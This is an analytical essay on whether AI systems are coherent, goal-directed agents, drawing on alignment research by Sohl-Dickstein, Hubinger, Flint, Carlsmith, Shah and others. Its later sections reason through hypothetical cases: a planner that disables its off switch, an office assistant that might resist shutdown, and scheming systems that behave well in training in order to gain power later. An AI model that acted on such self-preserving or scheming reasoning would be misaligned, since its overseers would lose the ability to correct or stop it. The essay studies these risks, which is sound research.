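Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted the common view that more intelligent systems pursue their goals more consistently, and ran a small survey to test it. One scientist listed well-known AI models, and others listed non-human organisms, famous people and human organisations, for a total of 60 entities. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed set of goals. The rankers did not know the hypothesis, and each received the list in a random order.

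Within each category (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group judged it. AI models seemed much less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, since extra intelligence survives in animals only if it helps them reproduce. The results also fit Don Ross's view that insects, with their unchanging preferences, are clearer examples of agents than people are.

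The survey collected opinions from eleven scientists with similar backgrounds, all of whom Sohl-Dickstein knew. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. People may also judge a creature incoherent because they don't understand its plan. Sohl-Dickstein points out that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but harder to follow. A commenter in the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes a related point, that a creature can look less coherent because it reacts less mechanically, and may be more goal-directed for that reason.

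A system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein treats a system's effective ability as roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective ability of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 30% has an effective ability of 30.

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

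error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, as when it always chooses the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is variance as a share of the total error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent. They applied it to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about safety.

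Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in programming tasks, with the number of actions. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared repeated attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. Within one model family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

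A rise in incoherence does not always mean more erratic behaviour. Suppose a small model has a bias term of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, while a larger one has a bias term of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, even though the larger model's variance is less than half the smaller one's. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a different objection, that a broken model which gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent, and so would a rock. Low incoherence is therefore not evidence that a system has goals.

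High incoherence, where most of a system's error comes from variance rather than bias, is not evidence that the system lacks goals. A falcon with poor eyesight might miss pigeons to the left and right, making its errors almost all variance, but it would still be hunting pigeons. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the larger networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps towards it. If that is right, the ability to aim at an outcome and the ability to pursue it reliably can develop at different speeds in the same kind of system.

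### The model, the character or the whole system

The features may also belong to different things. When someone says that an AI agent booked a flight, the agent could be the trained network, the character that the network plays, or the whole system with its scaffold and memory.

The network is the most stable of these, because it stays the same from one conversation to the next. But it can serve thousands of users at once, and may be producing arguments for a rent increase in one conversation and against it in another. If the network has goals, they must be very general, such as predicting text or giving the kind of answers its training rewarded.

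In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays a role, as an actor does. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. On this view, the helpful assistant is a character that has preferences and reasons in the way that Hamlet does. The objection is that this character, unlike Hamlet, can affect the real world, for example by booking a flight. If the character's supposed wishes decide what the tools do, it matters less that they are part of a performance. The software around the model could also have it write down its object at the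 start, which would give the character a settled choice.

The whole system is the best candidate if an agent has to act directly on the world and keep a goal for weeks, because neither the network nor the character can do that without the scaffold. But treating the system as the agent has odd results. If an operator replaces the network with a newer one and leaves the notes, accounts and unfinished tasks as they were, the system keeps its goals but has a different mind. If the operator instead moves the old network to a new scaffold with empty notes, the skills and manner stay but the goals disappear.

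Abel and colleagues would expect this, since on their view any boundary around an agent is a choice. That choice affects what a measurement describes. METR measures the time horizon of a network together with a scaffold that METR selects for it, while Everitt and colleagues tested models without scaffolds. A low score for goal-directedness and a long time horizon could therefore both be correct for "the same" AI, because the score describes the network alone and the time horizon describes the network with its scaffold.

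Some writers would say that none of the candidates is an agent. In a 2025 article, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues describe large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing or libraries, through which people use what other people know. This description fits a bare language model well, but it fits a long-running agent less well, because such an agent, unlike a library, can look for another flight when the first one is full. One can accept that the network is a cultural technology and still hold that a system built around it pursues goals.

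### Separable parts or a passing stage

One reading of this evidence is that agency consists of separable parts. Whether a network can act directly or start tasks on its own depends on its scaffold. Models that could measure accurately didn't always do so, and models that can finish a week's worth of programming still do poorly on work that calls for judgement. Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule, and systems that pursue one fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems. They infer that we shouldn't expect AI systems to pursue one without considerable effort to make them do so. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare among all possible ones, and training routinely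 produces them.

On the other reading, the separation is temporary. Developers use reinforcement learning to build systems that finish long projects. A system that forgets its goal or stops checking its work halfway through gets no reward, so training on long tasks should favour planning and persistence together, as natural selection did in animals. The gaps that Everitt and Arike found in the models of 2024 and 2025 would then resemble the clumsiness of a young animal. This kind of training works best where a computer can check the result, as Newsroom America notes of coding and mathematics, so the features should come together there first. The newest time horizons fit that expectation, though they measure success rather than persistence.

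Training on long tasks gives more reason to expect planning and persistence than to expect lasting goals or self-initiated action. A contractor can plan well and persist on every job without caring about any of the jobs afterwards or looking for work unasked. Similarly, a system could pursue each user's goal to the end and have no goal that lasts from one user to the next. Training might still accidentally produce a lasting preference, such as a general tendency to seek whatever looks like a high score. Researchers would have to test for such a preference across many unrelated tasks, because a system could succeed at any one of them with or without it.

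Existing tests don't yet show which reading is right, because researchers ran them on different models from different years, some with scaffolds and some without. A better study would run every test on the same large set of recent models, with the same scaffold, and check whether the models that drift least also plan best and have the most consistent preferences after controlling for ability. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the features depend on one another. Developers might add them all, as carmakers put both a heater and a radio in nearly all new cars because buyers want both, though either works without the other. In that case, AI systems would usually have all the features, but an engineer could still build one with only some of them.

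## Can arguments about AI risk rest on clear cases alone?

If engineers can build systems with some features of agency and not others, knowing that a system is an "agent" reveals little about whether it is dangerous. But people who warn about advanced AI usually start from a clear case rather than a definition of the word. They describe a clear agent, such as a machine that compares many plans and carries out the one most likely to achieve its goal, and argue that some future system will behave the same way because it is similar. If such arguments work, people can judge the danger without first settling what an agent is.

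A clear case of this kind is a paradigm. The argument runs:

1. The paradigm has a worrying property.
2. The new system resembles the paradigm.
3. So the new system probably has the worrying property too.

The conclusion follows only if the cases resemble each other in the features that produce the property. Many coral snakes, which are venomous, have red, yellow and black bands, but several harmless snakes have similar bands. The bands are therefore a poor guide to whether a snake is dangerous, while venom glands are a good one because they produce the venom.

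### Why a planner would resist shutdown

In many of these arguments, the worrying property is a tendency to resist interference, including shutdown. Suppose a planning machine's only goal is to finish a bridge. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses the switch before the bridge is finished. If nobody does, the machine has an 80% chance of success, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Disabling the switch removes the risk of shutdown but takes time, which lowers the chance of success from 80% to 78%. A machine that picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, without needing to be afraid or angry.

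This result depends on five features:

- The machine chooses actions by their predicted outcomes.
- The outcome it aims at comes after the possible shutdown.
- It predicts that a shutdown would prevent that outcome.
- It is able to disable the switch.
- Nothing else in the way it chooses, such as a strong preference for leaving controls alone, outweighs the gain.

If any one of these is missing, this reason for disabling the switch no longer applies. A route-finding app, for example, compares thousands of routes and picks the best, but none of its options involves doing anything to the phone it runs on.

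The other common paradigm is a human with a project. A novelist whose landlord keeps cutting off the electricity will find some way to go on writing. She wants to finish the book, but pride or anger may also drive her, and a machine could plan and converse as she does without having those emotions. People also often give way, because they care about other things. So the human case shows that a planner doesn't have to be ideal to resist interference, but it is a weaker guide to when a machine will do so.

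The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a report on whether AIs might deceive the people training them, thinks most discussion of AI alignment relies on paradigms like these. Such discussion assumes that we can predict certain advanced AIs well by treating them roughly like the agents in economics, game theory and ordinary social life.

### Clear cases of things that are not agents

A foil is a clear non-example used to test a definition or an argument. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan uses a bottle cap as a foil for a definition of optimisation. Optimisation in this literature means pushing things towards whatever scores well on some measure, called the objective function. Under the definition Filan tests, a system optimises an objective function to the extent that the function's value is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap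 on a bottle of water meets this definition because far more water stays in the bottle with the cap than without it. But the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimising.

Filan did not find this example very compelling. Under a version of the definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the cap does not count as an optimiser, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimiser". Filan's liver is a harder case because it has no such simple description. Without it Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise Filan's bank balance much further, yet it is not optimising the bank balance.

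Filan later found the opposite error. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a competent Go player imagines the results of various moves and picks the promising ones. Unknown to the player, the champion Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if the player starts making bad moves or vanishes. Removing the player would improve that side's chances, so by the definition the player isn't optimising for a win. One commenter replied that if the player's only goal is for this side to win, failing to hand over to Shin is poor optimisation. But the player doesn't know about Shin, so the reply works only if we ignore what the player believes.

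Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Engineers could then check a program before running it, which matters if running it might be dangerous.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used a different foil against an argument that very intelligent systems are dangerous. According to the argument, inconsistent preferences are exploitable. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit, three pence poorer. A very intelligent system would presumably avoid this, and would therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The argument's last premise is that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous.

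Shah replied with the example of a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator controls its motors. Like a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal, the robot perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards whatever it does, but nobody would expect it to seize power.

Another robot might aim to twitch as much as possible in the future. It might look the same as this one in a laboratory for weeks, but it would have a reason to protect its power supply and to stop people dismantling it, which this one lacks. Both robots maximise a utility function, so that can't be what makes the second one dangerous.

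Shah was not arguing that advanced AI will be safe. A commenter on his argument divided the case for danger into the claim that the AI cares about future outcomes and the claim that a highly capable AI that cares about them will seek power. The theorems about consistent choice do not establish the first claim, but facts about training might, since developers often reward systems for results, and a system that ran in circles would score badly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a middle position, that considerations of consistency push systems towards goal-directed behaviour. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, denying that any theorem shows an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid exploitation.

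Dennett's test credits a thing with goals if doing so helps to predict it. A metal ball that someone steers with a magnet under a table passes this test, because it goes round obstacles and reaches its target, but the goal belongs to the person holding the magnet. Whose goal it is matters for risk because it affects whom one has to stop. A chatbot that writes fraudulent emails for a swindler is like the ball in that the fraud ends when the swindler goes away. If the chatbot carried on by itself, it would be more like the person with the magnet.

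The last contrast case is a version of Ned Block's conversation machine. This device has a table listing every situation the bridge-building machine could meet and the action that machine would choose in each. The device only looks up its next action, so it behaves exactly like the planner without planning anything. This refutes any claim that planning consists in a certain pattern of behaviour. But the example offers little reassurance about risk, because the device will still disable the switch if its table lists that action.

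But nobody could build such a table for a wide range of situations. With only ten possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 observations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that behaves like a good planner across that range must work out at least some of its answers. An argument about machines that people might build can therefore mostly ignore the table, although a definition that has to cover every conceivable case must deal with it.

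### Two definitions of an optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it runs no search. They accept that, in a trivial sense, even a brick has the objective of behaving like a brick.

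They chose this definition because of a worry about training. A learning algorithm searches for network weights that do well on a task, and the network it finds might itself carry out a search, with a different objective. In their example, a system is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training results would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

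Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour over time. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the program still reaches the right answer. Builders working on a house are another example, since they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimising system with respect to its orbit, because it doesn't return to the orbit after a nudge.

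Applied to the foils, the definitions give these results:

| Case | Higher score than if it were absent | Internal search | Convergence on a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes, for keeping water in | No | No, since spilt water does not return |
| Liver | Yes, for the bank balance | No | No, for the bank balance |
| Go player with a champion behind | No | Yes | Yes, at least against weaker opponents |
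| Twitching robot | Only for an invented objective | No | No |
| Ball moved by a magnet | Yes, for reaching the target | Not in the ball | Yes, for ball, magnet and person together |
| Lookup table that copies a planner | Yes | No | Yes |

Both definitions do better than the one Filan attacked, and they disagree only about the last two cases. Hubinger and colleagues' definition correctly locates the planning in the magnet case, whereas Flint deliberately considers the whole system and doesn't ask which part is in charge. Flint's definition does better with the lookup table if the question is what will happen to the off switch.

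Neither definition identifies exactly the dangerous systems. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search is enough to make a system pursue a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Flint's definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, much like Nagel's marble in a bowl, although Flint counts it as only a weak case. A reader also pointed out that whether the bottle counts depends on its cap. If the cap let water molecules in but not out, all the water in a sealed room would eventually collect in the bottle, and the bottle would become an optimising system.

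Another reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the definition would cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which differ greatly from the risks of AI and need different remedies. This reviewer proposed that an agent must also learn, that is, be able to steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing which of them it is in. Flint does distinguish a robot from a rolling ball, noting that changing a few entries in the robot's memory can give it a new target, while no change that small will make the ball roll somewhere else.

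According to *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers who study the theory of agents, no formal definition of optimisation is currently accepted, and people tend to feel they know it when they see it. The page counts systems like the rolling ball as optimisers and adds that the more interesting optimisers are agents. That may be true, but it relies on the word "agent", which "optimiser" was supposed to help explain.

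### Intuitions as evidence

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what alignment researchers and others had written about goal-directedness. They used shared intuitions as data, in roughly the way that scientists use experimental results. A definition should agree with people's judgements about simple and obvious cases, and anyone who rejects one of these judgements needs a definition that does well on most of the others. They extracted five tests:

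- Goals cannot be just any utility functions, or even the twitching robot would have one.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation in terms of goals should improve on a mechanical one.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their surroundings change.
- More goal-directed systems should pursue goals over longer periods.
- A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but a more goal-directed one should move towards it more efficiently.

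This method uses clear cases well, because it can reject a definition without first deciding how to classify thermostats or companies. But the five intuitions come from different sources. The reviewers found the intuition about long periods mainly in writing on AI alignment. Psychologists and Dennett do not require it, so on their accounts a creature that cares only about its next meal can be goal-directed. The reviewers suggest that alignment researchers emphasise long-term goals because the dangers that concern them, such as deception and power-seeking, involve distant outcomes.

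It is reasonable to design a concept for studying danger in this way, but the fact that a system fits the concept is then not evidence that the system is dangerous. Someone might call a chess program goal-directed because it wins efficiently, and then conclude that it will make long-term plans because goal-directed systems do. The program's efficiency is like the bands on the snake. Commenting on a draft of the review, Shah similarly thought that its section on explaining systems by their goals described what people mean by "goal-directed", but doubted that people could learn much about AI risk from the resulting definition.

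### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Many arguments about AI risk treat the planning machine and the human as versions of the same thing. Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness makes the difference between them clearer. A system's goal-directedness is clean if one can separate its goal from the machinery that pursues it, such as its picture of the world and its ability to reason about means. One could then change the goal without changing the machinery, as when typing a new destination into a route-finding app. Goal-directedness is messy if the behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, so that goals, beliefs and skills are hard to tell apart. Carlsmith does not regard the distinction as fully clear, and relates it to a scale from rigid behaviour, like that of the sphex wasp, to behaviour that adapts to new circumstances.

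Carlsmith suspects that humans fall somewhere between acting on explicit reasoning and acting on habit. People can reason their way through a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie from a jar as they walk past, without deciding to. A bond trader's instincts may work better than explicit calculation in the bond market, then fail in the cryptocurrency market. Habits are quick and take little computation, so even very advanced AIs may rely on them to some extent.

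This affects the argument that an AI might scheme, that is, behave well in training only because it calculates that doing so will protect its goals and help it gain power later. Proponents often assume that a schemer would do about as well on each task as a system that sincerely wanted to do it, because the same machinery can serve either goal. Carlsmith tests this assumption by imagining two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities. Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would keep interfering with his work, however hard he tried.

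Carlsmith also thinks scheming may require a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than much of an AI's training does. A schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation, and the schemer must be ready to stop behaving well when the time comes. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts its play in order to win, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to scheme.

Messy systems can still be dangerous, as human history shows. But the human case supports only the conclusion that an AI with messy goals might seek power or resist interference. The claim that it will do so consistently, and hide its intentions until the best moment, depends on the AI resembling the ideal planner. Carlsmith considers relying too much on expected-utility maximisers one of the most likely ways that thinking about alignment could be badly wrong.

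### Do alignment researchers need a definition?

Some alignment researchers think they can manage without a definition of agency. In an online discussion, one participant called agents an empirical cluster, a group of things that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets. Given about twenty cases, the participant readily counted a dog, an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, called a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all, and thought the question unhelpful for a bacterium's membrane. The participant preferred to discuss the safety-relevant properties of particular systems and leave the borderline cases alone.

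A contributor to another discussion compared agency to tables and democracy, which also lack formal definitions. They proposed identifying the kinds of thinking that dangerous systems would share, such as long-term planning, and training systems not to have the ones that add a lot of danger but little usefulness.

The participant who spoke of a cluster faced the objection that giving up rigour is a great loss in AI safety, and replied that rigour matters only for plans that depend on a precise definition of agency, most of which are not good plans. One example would be giving an AI the aim of serving the interests of all agents, which would require it to know what counts as one. A more serious problem is that AI systems may have some features of the cluster, such as planning, without others, such as lasting aims, so belonging to the cluster would be weak evidence of any one feature. The position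 therefore works only if people actually name the relevant properties and do not go back to arguing from the word "agent".

Others hold that unclear central terms hide bad inferences. Shah gives evidence for this when he says that some readers had come to believe that mathematics alone showed that intelligent systems would have dangerous goals. One reviewer of his argument thought a better definition of goal-directedness would clear up much of the confusion. But Shah exposed the mistake without a definition, using a robot that everyone agreed was not goal-directed. He said openly that his category of goal-directed behaviour rested on intuitions. The term that misled people was "expected-utility maximiser", which has an exact mathematical definition.

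This suggests that clear cases are more useful for refuting arguments about risk than for supporting them. One clear counterexample is enough to show that an inference fails. To support an inference from the planning machine to an office assistant, we need to know which features produce the machine's behaviour and whether the assistant has them.

A 2026 online post makes a different criticism of relying on clear cases. It accepts that agency is a useful concept but objects to treating agents as a fundamentally different kind of thing from non-agents. According to the post, people who do this tend to assume that real agency is ideal utility maximisation and that human agency is a muddled, imperfect version of it. They then expect AI systems to become more like the ideal as they improve.

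The writer argues that the usual reason for this expectation, the threat of exploitation, is weak. Suppose someone prefers being a good lawyer to being a bad one, and a good writer to a bad one, but has no preference between being a good lawyer and a good writer and doesn't regard them as equally good. This person's preferences are incomplete, so no single scale of value represents them. But nobody can exploit this person as long as they refuse to change career for anything that isn't strictly better.

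One commenter asked what "natural kind" meant, because by a loose standard agency is as natural a kind as many others in biology. The same commenter pointed out that many accounts of agency do not use utility maximisation, so objections to the ideal maximiser do not apply to them. Another argued that companies would make money from AI systems that pursued goals single-mindedly, such as one that could run a business, so somebody would probably build them whatever researchers thought about agency. The writer answered that real companies and markets are also messier than economic theory, and that such incentives are only part of the explanation.

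The writer also warned that a useful picture can affect the thing it describes. The physicist Leo Szilard, the writer says, told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This encouraged caution and had no effect on the uranium. Picturing AI systems as single-minded maximisers may encourage caution too, but developers can end up training new systems on text that contains this picture, which could help make it true.

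### One argument in two versions

Suppose that a company starts using an AI office assistant, a language model with tools that can work on a report for several days. Here is an argument about it:

1. Agents resist shutdown, because they can't achieve their goals once they are off.
2. The office assistant is an agent.
3. So the office assistant will resist shutdown.

The argument is convincing only because "agent" changes meaning between the premises. People accept the first premise because they are thinking of something like the bridge-building machine, and the second because the assistant uses tools, works for days and has "agent" in its product name. Nobody has yet shown that the second premise is true if "agent" means a system with the bridge-builder's five features, or that the first is true if it means a language model with tools.

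The argument is more informative if it uses the five features instead of the word.

- **Choosing by predicted outcomes.** The assistant has this feature in part. It compares ways of writing the report, but it may also follow patterns from its training without considering the results.
- **An outcome after the shutdown.** If the report is due on Friday, the assistant has this feature until Friday. After that it needs some goal that outlasts the task.
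- **Predicting the effect of a shutdown.** The assistant can work out that it won't finish the report if someone switches it off. Whether this will affect what it does is less certain.
- **The ability to prevent it.** This depends on what the company allows the assistant to control.
- **Nothing that outweighs the gain.** The assistant's developers may have trained it to accept shutdown, but it is hard to check how well this works in unfamiliar situations.

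Suppose that the probabilities of the five features are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, each assuming that the assistant has the features before it. The probability that it has all five is then about 0.10. If the company restricts the assistant's permissions and this lowers the fourth probability to 0.05, the probability of all five falls to about 0.01. These numbers are invented, but unlike the first version of the argument, the calculation shows where a precaution would help and by how much.

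"Chooses" and "predicts" in the second version are vague too, but the vagueness does less harm here because people who disagree about whether the assistant really predicts anything can still agree on how to test it. They could bring the deadline forward, tell the assistant that somebody else will finish the report, or give it access to its own controls in a simulation, and see whether its behaviour changes.

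The list also describes only one route to the behaviour. A language model might resist shutdown because it is imitating stories in which machines do so. In the discussion of Shah's argument, a commenter described how a chess program could harm other programs without representing them at all. If the program uses up a computer's memory, the operating system may close other programs to free some. The chess program can then examine more positions and win more games, so training might reinforce using up memory early. Another researcher has argued that an AI needs no goals to be dangerous, since it might make large and irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop them. So even if the planner's route has a probability of 0.01, the total probability of harm from the assistant could be higher.
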